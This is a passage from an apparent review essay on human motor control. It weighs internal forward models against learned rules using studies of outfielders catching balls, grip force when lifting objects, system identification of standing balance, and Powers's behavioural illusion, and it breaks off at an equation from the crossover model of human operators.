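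People can also learn to anticipate a target without modelling its motion. *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target* (Zhao, 2015) describes experiments in which people learned to turn early for a target that was about to change speed. If the target was hidden after the change, they turned by a constant angle, which looks more like a habit than a simulation. Zhao and Warren discuss a similar study from 2009 by Diaz, Phillips and Fajen, in which participants controlled their speed with a pedal and learned to accelerate before the moment when the target usually did. A model with a look-ahead of half a second to a second fitted their behaviour best. The participants missed nearly half the time, and Diaz and colleagues thought they might have learned a direct link between what they saw and how to press the pedal.

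Eye movements support the predictive account better. Márquez and Treviño report that people watching a target that is about to rebound look towards its later path before it gets there. Hand and body movements are harder to interpret. One common measure counts a movement as predictive if the hand is closer to the target's projected future position than to its present one. Márquez and Treviño warn that fast reactive corrections can produce the same score, especially if the target turns abruptly or the recording is coarse. They conclude from their review that neither prediction nor reaction alone accounts for interception, and that people shift the balance between them as conditions change.

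### A planner that obeys the rules

Belousov and colleagues asked how an ideal predictor would run. They programmed a simulated catcher with an explicit internal model of ball flight. It estimates the positions and velocities of the ball and of its own body, and these estimates are less certain when the ball is away from the centre of its gaze. At each step, it plans a sequence of movements to get close to the ball while keeping effort and uncertainty low. It carries out only the first movement, then looks again and makes a new plan. The researchers set its top speeds from Usain Bolt's sprints and from records for running backwards.

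The researchers first tested the planner on a ball that flew 15 metres in 3 seconds, with the catcher starting about 6 metres from the landing point, as in an earlier experiment with people. Although they had not programmed any of the four rules into the planner, its run satisfied all of them about as closely as human runs had. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the bearing angle stayed within about 5 degrees of constant, the catcher's turning followed the bearing angle, and the ball appeared to climb in a straight line. The match held when the researchers doubled all the distances.

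Obeying an optical rule is therefore no evidence that a player lacks an internal model. The planner uses such a model and can still obey the rule. If small random disturbances make the ball's flight hard to forecast, an early prediction of the landing point is close to a guess, and the best plan is to keep watching and correcting.

Belousov and colleagues then sent the ball too far for the catcher to reach while running backwards. The planner made the catcher turn away, sprint and turn back to find the ball, and all the rules failed. In further simulations they varied two ratios: the unpredictability of the flight to the noise in the catcher's vision, and the catcher's reaction time to the duration of the flight. When the reaction time was long and the flight was predictable, the catcher turned and ran straight to the landing point. When the flight was unpredictable, it kept turning back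 to look. When both the reaction time and the unpredictability were large, it missed.

Belousov and colleagues conclude that only an internal model can explain the planner's behaviour when it turns away from the ball. This is true of the planner because it was built with one. A person might behave the same way using a cruder method, such as sprinting in the direction that seemed right at first and then looking up. The study contains no new human data, so it shows what an ideal predictor would do, but not whether outfielders predict the ball's path.

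The effect of predictability fits evidence from other kinds of movement. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) reports that walkers on rough ground plan at least five steps ahead and take longer routes to avoid changes in height, and that this trade-off depends on leg length. Because rocks don't move, a plan made five steps ahead still works when the walker gets there. There is much less reason to plan that far ahead when catching a fly ball in the wind.

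One could try to separate the accounts by how well they cope with delay. Straub and Rothkopf found that noise and delay quickly broke the constant bearing rule in their simulations, but other rules may cope better. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, models reaching with a rule that uses information about time instead of distance, stays stable despite nerve delays and needs no forward model. Reaching for an object differs from running under a ball, but this result weakens the general argument that stable control under delay requires a model.

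### Changing gravity

A fielder can use optical acceleration cancellation without any value for gravity, but needs one to predict when the ball will land. Changing gravity should therefore reveal whether people rely on a stored value of gravity.

McIntyre, Zago and colleagues ran this test in orbit, in *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?* (2001). Astronauts caught a ball that moved towards them at a steady speed, with no effective gravity to accelerate it. Their muscles tensed for the catch too early, as though the ball were going to speed up on its way down. Studies that hide the target provide similar evidence. According to Márquez and Treviño, people predict a target's motion better when it moves as it would under gravity, particularly while it is out of sight.

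These results show that people carry over some information about gravity from past experience, which is an internal model at least in the implicit sense. They don't show that people calculate with that information, because someone who had learned on Earth to tense their arm when a ball looks a certain size and appears to grow at a certain rate would also tense it too early in orbit.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, brought the gravity test to running. In their model, the player estimates the flight time from the ball's appearance. At launch, a ball of diameter s that takes up a visual angle θ is at a distance of s/θ. If its elevation angle is growing at a rate ω, its upward speed is ωs/θ. A ball comes back down after twice its upward speed divided by g, so

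T = 2ωs / gθ.

With similar formulas for the landing position, the player can divide the remaining distance by the remaining time and run at that speed, updating the estimates throughout. A player who predicts the landing point and paces the run this way arrives at the same time as the ball, as McLeod and Dienes's players did.

Under normal gravity, this model and generalised acceleration cancellation predict almost the same runs. If gravity changes, a player who still assumes Earth's value of g gets the time wrong. Aguado and López-Moliner let the player use a mixture,

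g = w × (Earth's gravity) + (1 − w) × (simulated gravity),

where w is the weight on Earth's value. For a flight of 3.5 seconds in gravity 10 per cent above normal, a player with w = 1 would expect 3.85 seconds, and one with w = 0 would be exactly right.

Twelve people did the task in virtual reality, but one was excluded because of noisy eye-tracking data. Each person ran for 900 virtual footballs, launched from 40 metres away and landing 3 metres from where the person stood. Gravity and ball size were each normal, 10 per cent above normal or 10 per cent below. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants headed for where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height. They got no feedback on how well they had done.

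Gravity clearly affected the runners' paths. In stronger gravity, they swung further away from the ball, as the predictive model predicts for someone who overestimates the time left. The optical rule predicted movement towards the ball. The best-fitting weight on Earth's gravity was 0.192, which for the 3.5-second flight means an initial error of only about 0.06 seconds. The predictive model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in running speed both sideways and in depth, while the optical rule accounted for 94 per cent sideways and 96 per cent in depth.

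The gap between those percentages is small, and the predictive model had an advantage because Aguado and López-Moliner fitted w to data from all three gravities, while the optical rule had no matching parameter. To make up for this, they reran the comparison with one and then two of the rule's control terms free to change with gravity. The rule still failed to reproduce the pattern in the paths. The direction in which people swerved is therefore better evidence than the percentages. It counts against this version of the optical rule, but the study didn't test a rule that uses a relationship, learned from experience, between a ball's size and angular speed and its flight time. The predictive model also failed to capture the effect of gravity on sideways speed. With only 11 people, whose paths the researchers averaged before fitting, the study provides little information about how much players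 differ.

The timing errors in people's button presses fitted a w of about 0.5, with a confidence interval that excluded 0.192. People also pressed too early for large balls and too late for small ones, as if they partly assumed a normal football, although ball size barely affected their paths. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on what they already know once the ball is out of sight. That is plausible and agrees with the earlier studies of hidden targets, but the model becomes harder to refute if w can take a new value for each task.

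Aguado and López-Moliner doubt that the players' brains represent Earth's gravity. They lean towards treating gravity as a fact about the environment that limits how well anyone could perform, and suggest that what the player sees could signal the simulated gravity without any stored estimate. On that reading, their model is as-if. Evidence that a single stored value of gravity guided both the running and the button presses would support an explicit model. The two weights are compatible with this, because people could combine one stored value with vision in different proportions, but they don't show that both tasks use the same value.

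## Tightening the grip before the load changes

The studies of fielders and walkers leave open whether people use a forward model that predicts only a fraction of a second ahead. Much of the behavioural evidence for such a model comes from people moving an object held between finger and thumb. They tighten their grip as the object begins to pull on their fingers, or slightly earlier, which is too soon for the tightening to be a response to the pull.

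### How hard the fingers have to squeeze

The load force acts along the surface of the fingertips and tends to make the object slide. The grip force presses each digit into the side of the object. If an object of mass m accelerates upwards at a, the load is

L = m(g + a),

where g is gravity. At each of the two digits, friction can resist up to μG, where G is the grip force and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. To keep hold of the object, a person therefore needs

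G > L / 2μ.

An object of 0.3 kg, a little lighter than a full can of drink, loads the fingers with 2.9 newtons when held still. If μ is 0.6, holding it takes a grip of 2.5 newtons. When the arm lifts it with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the load rises to 4.4 newtons and the grip needed to 3.7 newtons. When the arm brakes at the same rate near the top, the load drops to 1.4 newtons and a grip of 1.2 newtons is enough.

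A constant grip of 3 newtons holds the object at rest, but the object starts to slip once its upward acceleration passes 2.2 metres per second squared. If the acceleration rises steadily from zero to 5 metres per second squared over a tenth of a second, the slip starts after 44 milliseconds. Sensory signals from the hand take about 90 milliseconds to correct the grip, according to Viviani and Lacquaniti (2015) in *Grip forces during fast point-to-point and continuous hand movements*, so the object would already be sliding.

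In practice people grip objects harder than they need to. Ebner-Karestinos, Thonnard and Bleyenheuft (2016), in *Precision Grip Control while Walking Down a Stair Step*, measured an average grip of 8.1 newtons on a 290-gram object, nearly three times the force at which it would have slipped. With that margin, a person could make the lift in the example without tightening their grip, but people tighten it anyway.

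### Grip and load rise together

Johansson and Westling reported in 1984 that grip and load rise together when people lift an object, and that people squeeze harder if it is heavier or more slippery. In 1993 Flanagan and Wing found a similar coupling when people moved an object they were already holding. The timing depends on the direction of movement. *Expectation of volitional arm movement has prolonged effects on the grip force* (Naik and Ambike, 2022) reports that in an upward movement, where the load peaks early, the grip starts to increase about 50 milliseconds before the object moves. In a downward movement, the load falls at first and peaks when the arm brakes, and the grip increases only after the movement has begun. If people simply squeezed whenever the arm was about to move, their grip would increase too early in downward movements.

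In 1997, Flanagan and Wing connected the held object to a motor that could make the load depend mainly on acceleration, speed or position. These loads peak at different points in the same movement. A load that depends on speed is greatest in the middle, when the hand is moving fastest. One that depends on position acts like a spring and is greatest where the hand has stretched it furthest. Grip rose and fell with the load in all three conditions.

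The argument for a forward model starts from this timing. The grip changes with the load or before it, so the sensation of that load can't have caused the change. The nervous system must have used information it had earlier, and it already has the command it is sending to the arm. If a copy of that command goes to a forward model of the arm and object, the model can predict the load, and the hand can tighten to match.

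The last step is less certain than the others, because a learned rule could also produce the right grip without predicting a load. The timing supports at least an implicit model, but the forward model is explicit.

### Loads from other sources

*The effect of externally generated loading on predictive grip force modulation* (Witney and Wolpert, 2007) compared loads that people cause with loads that they don't. Each hand held a small object attached to a motor. On "linked" trials, a short upward pull by the left hand produced an equal and opposite load on the right-hand object, as if both hands held one object. On "external" trials, the motor loaded the right-hand object by itself. When the session mixed the two, grip in the right hand peaked 22 milliseconds before the load on linked trials and 54 milliseconds after it on external trials.

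Another session included "unlinked" trials, in which pulling with the left hand had no effect on the object in the right. Grip force in the right hand still rose by 4.6 newtons, compared with 6.7 on linked trials. This rise can't have been a reaction to the load, since the load didn't change. But a person who had only learned to squeeze with the right hand when pulling with the left would do the same.

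One of Witney and Wolpert's results fits such a habit slightly better than it fits an accurate forward model. After a few linked trials, the response on unlinked trials began to fade, dropping by 0.8 newtons from the first to the second. But if the motor pulled on the right-hand object between those two trials, the response rose by 2.1 newtons, even though the pull gave no information about what the left hand would cause. Participants could have updated a forward model as if the left hand had caused the pull, but a general strengthening of a learned response is at least as plausible.

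Leg movements can also change the load. Ebner-Karestinos and colleagues asked 12 people to walk down a single step while holding the 290-gram object. Grip and load both began to rise about a tenth of a second before the foot landed. The load led by less than 10 milliseconds, which is too short a lag for the grip to be a reaction. Grip then peaked 73 milliseconds after the load. The researchers interpret this late peak as a planned response that steadies the object after the jolt, although such a lag would normally suggest a reaction. They base this on earlier experiments in which people expecting a sudden load still showed the late increase in grip when the load never came.

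White (2015), in *The brain adjusts grip forces differently according to gravity and inertia*, asked whether grip depends only on the size of the load. A heavy object moved slowly can load the fingers as much as a light one moved fast. Six people moved objects of 235 to 733 grams up and down at four speeds, and White compared their grips when the load was close to 3.5 newtons. The baseline grip was higher for heavier objects and for faster movements, even though the load was about the same.

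White also tested three people in an aircraft flown to produce weightlessness, normal gravity and 1.8 times normal gravity. Their grip changed with gravity even where the loads overlapped. On average, one person gripped hardest in weightlessness, another in normal gravity and the third at 1.8 times normal. White concludes that the brain analyses where a load comes from. The results count against the idea that grip depends on the current load alone, but people may also leave a larger margin when a movement feels less certain. Naik and Ambike cite work by Hadjiosif and Smith in which grip responded more to the uncertainty of an outside load than to its expected size.

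### Patients without touch or with cerebellar damage

Nowak, Glasauer and Hermsdörfer (2004), in *How predictive is grip force control in the complete absence of somatosensory feedback?*, studied G.L., a 54-year-old woman who had lost touch and the sense of limb position from the neck down more than 20 years earlier. She moved a held object with much the same accelerations as three healthy people, so the loads were similar. But she gripped far harder than necessary, and the pattern of her grip force over time didn't match the different loads that vertical and horizontal movements produce.

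If G.L. had a forward model, she could still send it a copy of each arm command. Nowak and colleagues conclude that predictive grip control needs at least occasional sensory feedback to keep the internal model up to date. A learned rule would also need feedback to stay accurate, and without touch she could not feel whether a squeeze had been too weak or too strong.

People with damage to the cerebellum also anticipate loads poorly when lifting objects, according to *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults* (de Witte, Matthijs and colleagues, 2026). The cerebellum shrinks with age, so de Witte and colleagues tested whether healthy older people have a similar problem, and found no sign of one. Grip force peaked an average of 21 milliseconds before the load did in adults under 36, 23 in those aged 55 to 70 and 41 in those over 80, with wide variation in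 every group. The oldest group did squeeze much harder when holding the object still, using 6.1 newtons where 1.2 would have been enough.

Timing and safety margin can therefore change separately, and only the timing is evidence of prediction. The patient studies tie this timing to the cerebellum, which could be storing either a forward model or a rule that links hand commands to arm movements.

### One command for arm and hand

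The main alternative is a joint policy, which takes a goal and an object and produces commands for the arm and hand together, without predicting the load. People would learn it by dropping things and squeezing harder than they needed to, until they used a suitable grip for each kind of movement.

The simplest joint policy sends the hand a scaled copy of the arm's command. This works fairly well whether the object resists like a weight, a spring or thick syrup, because the arm has to supply the force that loads the fingers. But a person using this rule would squeeze too hard while wearing a heavy wristband. Lifting an extra kilogram at the wrist with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 15 newtons more from the arm, but adds nothing to the load on the fingertips. A policy trained in a wider range of situations could avoid the mistake, so gripping correctly with the wristband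 on would rule out only the simple version.

*Prediction precedes control in motor learning* (Flanagan et al., 2003) provides the best evidence against a single learned command for both grip and arm. People moved an object with unfamiliar behaviour, which pushed the hand off its path. At first they adjusted their grip by reflex. They soon learned to adjust it in advance, but needed many more trials to learn to control the load with the arm. If one command governed both, the two should have improved together. The loads were also presumably still changing while people learned to control the arm, so a fixed pattern of squeezing would not have matched them.

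This order of learning fits a forward model that people learn quickly and then use to train the arm, but it also fits two policies that learn at different rates. Grip is an easier problem because a squeeze only has to be strong enough, while the arm has to push in the right direction with the right force. The hand's policy could take the arm's current command as an input without making an explicit prediction. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single inseparable command for hand and arm, but not against two linked policies.

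Several influences combine to set grip force. In *Superposition of Automatic and Voluntary Aspects of Grip Force Control in Humans*, Danion (2013) had people move an object against an elastic band, which loaded it once per cycle, while deliberately squeezing it twice per cycle. Their grip force showed both rhythms at once. Naik and Ambike asked 16 people to hold an object still, sometimes knowing that they would soon have to move it. When they expected to move it, they gripped it harder for at least five seconds. The brain had not yet sent a command to move the arm, so a copy of that command can't explain the increase. A forward model could work from a planned movement instead, but people might also grip harder when they expect to need a firmer hold.

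### Referent positions and soft fingertips

Pilon, De Serres and Feldman (2007), in *Threshold position control of arm movement with anticipatory increase in grip force*, try to explain the coupling without a predicted load. In their theory, the nervous system moves the arm by shifting a referent position, the position at which the arm's muscles begin to act. Muscles away from that position generate force that pulls the arm towards it. The hand has a referent aperture, a distance between finger and thumb that is smaller than the object. The object stops the digits from closing that far, and they press on it in proportion to the gap:

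grip force = k × (actual aperture − referent aperture).

If k is 0.3 newtons per millimetre, a hand with a referent aperture of 30 millimetres grips a 40-millimetre object with 3 newtons of force. Narrowing the referent aperture to 25 millimetres raises the force to 4.5 newtons. Pilon and colleagues propose that people narrow it as they shift the arm's referent position, or slightly before, because they have learned that objects slip when the arm moves. The remaining adjustment comes from the soft pads of the fingertips, which the load squashes and shifts within the space between bone and object, so the grip force rises and falls in proportion to the load.

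This explains why grip would follow an elastic or viscous load as readily as an ordinary weight. But the pads can't explain Witney and Wolpert's unlinked trials, where grip rose without any load. Explaining those trials requires the learned narrowing, a joint policy expressed in positions instead of forces. G.L. is also a problem for an account that relies heavily on the pads, because her grip didn't follow the load properly, though nothing suggests her pads were abnormal. Her very firm grip may have reduced the pads' effect.

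Viviani and Lacquaniti looked for grip changes in a task where predicting the load would serve no purpose. Ten men squeezed an object at about half their maximum strength. Its shape made slipping almost impossible, yet their grip still varied as they moved it. In fast movements from one point to another, the grip tended to peak near the braking phase, although the load had already surged at the start. Five of the men also moved the object in horizontal circles with both hands. The load stayed about the same size throughout, but the grip rose on the part of the circle nearest the body.

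Viviani and Lacquaniti attribute these changes to the sluggishness of muscle. When one set of muscles relaxes as an opposing set tightens, their forces overlap for a moment and the squeeze increases. A simulation with a mass between two springs reproduced the main patterns. They acknowledge that the simulation doesn't explain how the nervous system controls the springs, and they accept that people rely on expectations about an object to set their grip before lifting it. Participants also squeezed unusually hard, which may stiffen the whole arm. Still, the study shows that some changes in grip need no prediction, so a rise in grip during movement is poor evidence for a forward model on its own. The changes on unlinked trials are harder to explain this way, because they depended on whether the previous trial had been linked.

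### A push on the shoulder

In *Long-Latency Feedback Coordinates Upper-Limb and Hand Muscles during Object Manipulation Tasks*, Crevecoeur, Thonnard and colleagues (2016) tested whether a forward model would be fast enough to coordinate the arm and hand after an unexpected push. Sixteen people held a 330-gram object while a robotic frame supported the arm. The frame pushed the arm towards or away from a target, and they had to reach for the target as soon as they felt the push. A push away from the target required a stronger shoulder correction, which then put a greater load on the fingers.

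If the nervous system first commands the shoulder, then predicts the load and then commands the hand, the hand muscles should respond later than the shoulder muscles. Crevecoeur and colleagues allow at least 10 milliseconds for the prediction and about 10 more for the signal to travel the extra distance to the hand, so they expected the hand muscles to begin reflecting the target's position at least 20 milliseconds after the shoulder muscles. Both began to do so at about 60 milliseconds. When the researchers repeatedly reran the analysis, leaving out a random tenth of the trials each time, the median gap was 1.9 milliseconds, and only about 1 per cent of the runs gave a gap of 20 milliseconds or more.

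The exact times are less certain than this suggests. The recordings were too noisy to time the response in each person, so the researchers pooled everyone's data and looked for when the difference became statistically significant. With a stricter threshold, the hand response began at about 80 milliseconds. The researchers argue that this estimate is too late, because average hand activity from 45 to 75 milliseconds already differed between the two kinds of push. That difference was small, however.

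Crevecoeur and colleagues explain the synchrony by a control rule that people prepare before the push. The rule uses feedback about the push to command the shoulder and hand together, taking the target and the held object into account. This joint policy is more flexible than a stored squeeze. It is predictive in the loose sense that the person has prepared for the task, but it doesn't need a copy of the arm command.

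The result applies to external pushes, and it rules out only a forward model that works in series after the shoulder command, during the earliest part of the response. The load peaked about 260 milliseconds after the push, so a forward model still had time to adjust the grip. In voluntary movements, a nervous system could also start predicting before the arm moves. Crevecoeur and colleagues found that grip increased with load at a similar rate after pushes and during voluntary reaches, and suggest that the same joint rule may contribute to both. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because any system that prevents slipping efficiently would relate grip to load in much the same way.

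### A test with an unfamiliar object

People tighten their grip before the load changes, so they can't be reacting only to the load they feel. They could still be using a learned joint policy, because practice can give such a policy the right timing for any familiar movement. Experimenters could distinguish this policy from a forward model of the object by testing whether what people learn with the arm transfers to a movement they make with the legs.

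Suppose people use their arms to lift an object that a motor resists in proportion to its speed, and practise until their grip peaks mid-movement, when the load does. They then hold the arm still relative to the body and raise the same object by straightening their knees. Someone with a forward model of the object could combine it with what they know about their legs, so their grip should peak mid-movement on the first attempt. Someone with a policy that only pairs arm and hand commands would have learned nothing specific to this movement, and would probably grip as they would for an ordinary weight, with a peak near the start. The test compares the timing of the peaks rather than their size because a cautious person may squeeze hard enough for either load.

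Existing studies come close to this test. In 1994 Flanagan and Tresilian found that grip follows load when people jump while holding an object, and Ebner-Karestinos and colleagues found much the same on a stair. But people have carried ordinary objects while jumping and climbing stairs since childhood, so they could have learned a separate rule for each activity. Immediate transfer with an unfamiliar object would be good evidence for an explicit model, because people would be applying what they had learned about the object to a second task without further practice. A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, since a forward model might work only for the limb used to learn it.

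## Standing balance and the problem of identifying a controller in a feedback loop

Squeezing an object harder barely changes the load on the fingers, so researchers who study grip can record the load and examine how the hand responds to it. Standing is harder to study this way. When a person sways forward, the calf muscles tighten and pull the body back, which changes the sway that the muscles respond to next. Because of this closed loop, recordings of sway and muscle activity reflect the properties of both the controller and the body. Researchers have to separate the two before they can ask whether the controller contains an internal model.

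### Why recording sway and muscle activity is not enough

Let y be the body's sway and u the command to the muscles. The plant P turns commands into sway, and the controller C turns sway into commands that oppose it:

y = Pu + d

u = −Cy + n.

Here d is any sway that the command didn't cause, such as sway from a draught, and n is any part of the command that isn't a response to sway, such as random nerve activity. In a real body, the size and timing of each response depend on how fast the signals vary, so P and C are complex numbers that change with frequency. The algebra is the same at every frequency, and ordinary numbers are enough to show the problem.

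Solving the two equations gives

y = (Pn + d) / (1 + PC)

u = (n − Cd) / (1 + PC).

An obvious way to estimate the controller is to regress the recorded u on the recorded y, which means dividing the average of u times y* by the average of |y|². The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which for an ordinary number is the number itself. If n and d are independent and have powers Sₙ and S_d, the factors of 1 + PC cancel and the estimate is

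(P*Sₙ − C S_d) / (|P|²Sₙ + S_d).

When only d varies, the estimate equals −C, which is correct. When only n varies, it equals 1/P, the inverse plant, and contains no information about the controller. Usually both vary. With P = 2, C = 3 and S_d = Sₙ, the estimate is (2 − 3)/(4 + 1) = −0.2, which is neither the controller's −3 nor the inverse plant's 0.5. A longer recording only brings the estimate closer to −0.2. If S_d fell to two-thirds of Sₙ, the estimate would be zero, and the person would seem not to be controlling their sway.

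Van der Kooij, van Asseldonk and van der Helm (2005), in *Comparison of different methods to identify and quantify balance control*, point out that many balance studies had made this mistake, for example by using linear regression or cross-correlation. Simpler descriptions of sway, such as its power at each frequency, have a related weakness: they depend on unmeasured disturbances inside the body and unmeasured noise in its sensors, so two people with the same controller can sway differently.

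### Adding a known disturbance

Researchers can solve this problem by disturbing the loop with a known signal r that is independent of the noise, so that the noise averages out. If r acts on the body, then y = Pu + d + r. The part of the sway due to r is r/(1 + PC), and the part of the command due to r is −Cr/(1 + PC). In the example these are r/7 and −3r/7, so the ratio of command to sway is −3, the correct value for the controller.

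To recover the plant, r has to enter the loop as part of the command instead: u = −Cy + n + r. The command then follows r with a strength of 1/7, and the sway follows r with a strength of 2/7. Dividing the sway's strength by the command's gives 2, which is P.

In experiments on standing, researchers can identify the controller by gently pushing or pulling the body, which disturbs it directly. They can identify the plant by moving the visual scene, because people partly mistake the scene's motion for their own and respond with their muscles, which then move the body. Both methods require that the disturbance act by no other route. For instance, a push must affect the muscles only by making the body sway, but someone wearing a harness may also feel it tug and respond to that.

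An experimenter who already knows the plant doesn't need a known disturbance. In the example, an experimenter who knew that P = 2 could calculate y − 2u, which equals d, and use d in place of r. *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance* (Lee, Zhang and Hogan, 2021) relies on similar prior knowledge, in the form of an assumed mechanical model of the body. The method estimates how the whole loop behaves from the way sway at one moment relates to sway at later moments, then uses the body model to work out the controller. It recovered the controller accurately in simulated standing, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it on people. Such a method is attractive because people may change how they balance when someone keeps pushing them. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which the strength of people's feedback changed with the size of the disturbance.

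### What the experiments on standing found

In *Sensorimotor integration in human postural control*, Peterka (2002) irregularly tilted the support surface, the visual surroundings or both by 0.5 to 8 degrees. The participants were healthy people and people with severe loss of the vestibular sense, the inner ear's sense of balance. For tilts of a given size, sway responded almost linearly to the tilt. As the tilts grew, healthy people swayed less in proportion to the tilt, which Peterka explained as a shift towards relying on the vestibular sense. People with severe vestibular loss could not make this shift.

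A simple feedback controller fitted the results. It responds to the angle and speed of the body's lean, after a delay that *Sensory integration of a light touch reference in human standing balance* puts at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. For healthy people, the corrective torque per degree of lean was always about a third more than was needed to resist gravity. For a person of 70 kilograms whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ankles, gravity adds about 10.8 newton-metres of torque per degree of lean, and the controller would oppose it with about 14.4. The fitted model also had a component that reduced the lean very slowly, much like the integrator on the boat.

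Standing therefore doesn't require a forward model to compensate for the delay. The controller partly compensates by responding to the speed of the lean, much as the lead rule for the moving dot added a multiple of the dot's speed. People may still use a forward model when standing, because a controller with one might also fit Peterka's data.

Peterka measured whole-body sway, which depends on both the plant and the controller, so estimating the controller required an assumption about the plant. Zhang (2010), in *Identifying Plant and Feedback in Human Postural Control*, notes that Peterka treated the body as a single rigid pendulum pivoting at the ankles. This works for slow sway, when the legs and trunk move together. Above about one cycle a second, they move in opposite directions, so a single-pendulum model could wrongly attribute an effect of the body's mechanics to the nervous system.

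In *Identification of Neural Feedback for Upright Stance in Humans*, Kiemel, Zhang and Jeka (2011) allowed the legs and trunk to move separately. Eighteen people stood while two devices pulled gently on them from behind, one at the waist and one at the shoulders, and a virtual scene moved in front of them. The researchers recorded leg and trunk angles and the electrical activity of muscles around the ankles and hips. They needed two independent pulls because they defined the controller as having two inputs, the leg and trunk angles. They used the moving scene to fit a mechanical model of the plant, and calculated which controller would be best for that plant under various goals.

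The controller they had identified was similar to one that keeps the body upright with close to the least possible muscle activity, but did not match controllers that work the muscles much harder to reduce sway. So a person who sways more than they have to isn't necessarily controlling their balance badly. The match also doesn't mean that the nervous system has a model of the body. The researchers used such a model to calculate the best controller, but a person could arrive at the same controller by gradually reducing effort over years of practice.

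Zhang's dissertation, which uses the same design, bears more directly on prediction. The controller compensated for the sluggishness of muscles and body when sway was slow, but not when it was fast. Zhang compares it with a controller that minimises muscle activity and suggests that an uncompensated delay may explain the shortfall. A nervous system with an accurate forward model should compensate for at least some of the delay, so this is evidence against such a model in standing, though it depends on taking minimal effort as the goal.

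In earlier work described in the dissertation, Zhang asked whether people interpret what they see using an internal model of a body with one joint or two. The visual scene slid, rotated about the ankles or rotated about the hips. People's responses fitted the one-joint model. This is a model in the as-if sense, because a rule that reduced all three motions to one signal for the muscles would produce the same responses.

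Identification can also show that a change in behaviour comes from the body, even when the movement alone could easily suggest that the nervous system has adopted a new plan. People usually correct small disturbances by moving at the ankles, but on a surface too short for their feet they move more at the hips, and researchers had often described this as a change of strategy. Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System*, had 20 students stand on a normal surface and on a surface half as long as their feet. Motors pulled at the waist and shoulders while the visual scene rotated and vibrators on the Achilles tendons disturbed the sense of ankle position. When the scene moved quickly, the trunk led the legs on the normal surface and the legs led the trunk on the short one. Hwang and colleagues link this reversal to the plant, though they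 also attribute part of the change to feedback.

The same methods are relevant to the claim, made by David Winter and colleagues in 1998, that the stiffness of the ankles alone could keep a person upright. Zhang cites later estimates of ankle stiffness that range from 15 to 90 per cent of the minimum needed. So the nervous system must also help keep a person upright, but how much it contributes is unsettled.

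The form of its contribution is uncertain too. *A Model of Postural Control in Quiet Standing* (Asai, Tasaka and colleagues, 2009) compares a controller that works continuously with one that switches on and off according to the body's lean and speed. The identification methods above assume that each part of the loop is roughly linear, so they would describe an intermittent controller by its average effect and miss the switching. Fitting models to natural sway doesn't easily show which kind of controller is at work either. In *Response to perturbation during quiet standing resembles delayed state feedback*, Zelei, Milton and colleagues (2021) consider such fits ambiguous because sway is so irregular, so they used pushes large enough to stand out from it.

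Newer studies still face these difficulties. *Different stabilizing mechanisms but a common task-level aim in standing and walking* describes separating body mechanics from feedback as methodologically challenging, and favours measuring their combined effect to get an overall view of stability. *Understanding the effects of real-time head position feedback on postural sway* examines how live information about head position changes the stability and randomness of sway when people try to stand still with their eyes closed. Stability and randomness are properties of the whole loop, so a change in either doesn't by itself show that the controller has changed.

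### The behavioural illusion

Instead of comparing the command with the sway, an experimenter might measure only how the command responds to a known disturbance d. From the equations above, that response is

u/d = −C / (1 + PC).

With P = 2 and C = 3, the response is −0.43. With C = 50, it is −0.495, and doubling C to 100 only changes it to −0.498. As C grows, the response approaches −1/P, or −0.5 here. A controller with a perfect inverse model would also respond with −0.5, because it would sense the disturbance and calculate the command that exactly cancels it. Strong feedback therefore looks like an inverse model even if the controller stores nothing about the plant.

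The psychologist William Powers named this the behavioural illusion. His *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When an insect moves across its view, the bird turns its head by almost exactly the same angle. This precision comes from geometry, because turning the head by some angle cancels the image shift caused by the insect moving through the same angle. An observer might instead credit precisely tuned nerves that convert the image's movement across the retina into the right turn, but if the head follows the insect well, the image hardly moves, so there is little movement to convert. The bird's nerves could be quite imprecise, as long as they respond strongly to any remaining error.

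Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal acts to keep its food supply at 2 pellets a minute. It presses 20 times a minute if the machine delivers a pellet for every 10 presses, and 40 times if each pellet takes 20 presses. If the experimenter also gives the animal half a pellet a minute for free, the rates drop to 15 and 30. When these numbers are plotted, the slopes come from the machine, though an experimenter might think they describe how the animal responds to reward. The only fact about the animal is that it keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute. Powers acknowledges that the effort of pressing would disturb this pattern if each pellet took too many presses.

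In Powers's experiments, practised participants used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down. Powers estimated that the loop gain, PC in the notation above, was typically at least 30 in magnitude. At that level, the response to the disturbance is within about 3 per cent of −1/P and contains very little information about the person.

A researcher can avoid the illusion by measuring what the controller senses. The ratio of command to sensed error is still −50 when C is 50. But the error is then only about a hundredth of the disturbance, so measurement noise can easily spoil the estimate.

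Standing is less open to the illusion than Powers's tasks because the loop gain is low, so the response to a push depends heavily on the controller. If we ignore the slow component that gradually reduces the lean, a steady push that produces 3.6 newton-metres of torque makes the 70-kilogram person lean by one degree, and the ankles then supply 14.4 newton-metres, four times the torque of the push. If the corrective torque per degree were twice as large, the person would lean by only a fifth of a degree and the ankles would supply 5.8 newton-metres, or 1.6 times the torque of the push. An inverse model would supply a torque exactly equal to that of the push.

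### People who control machines

Engineers found a similar difficulty when they studied pilots and other human operators. In the 1960s, Duane McRuer and colleagues developed the crossover model, which describes the person and the machine together. In a typical task, the operator watches an error on a display and moves a stick to keep it small. For disturbances in a middle range of speeds, the combination of person and machine behaves in much the same way whatever the machine:

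PC ≈ ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω).

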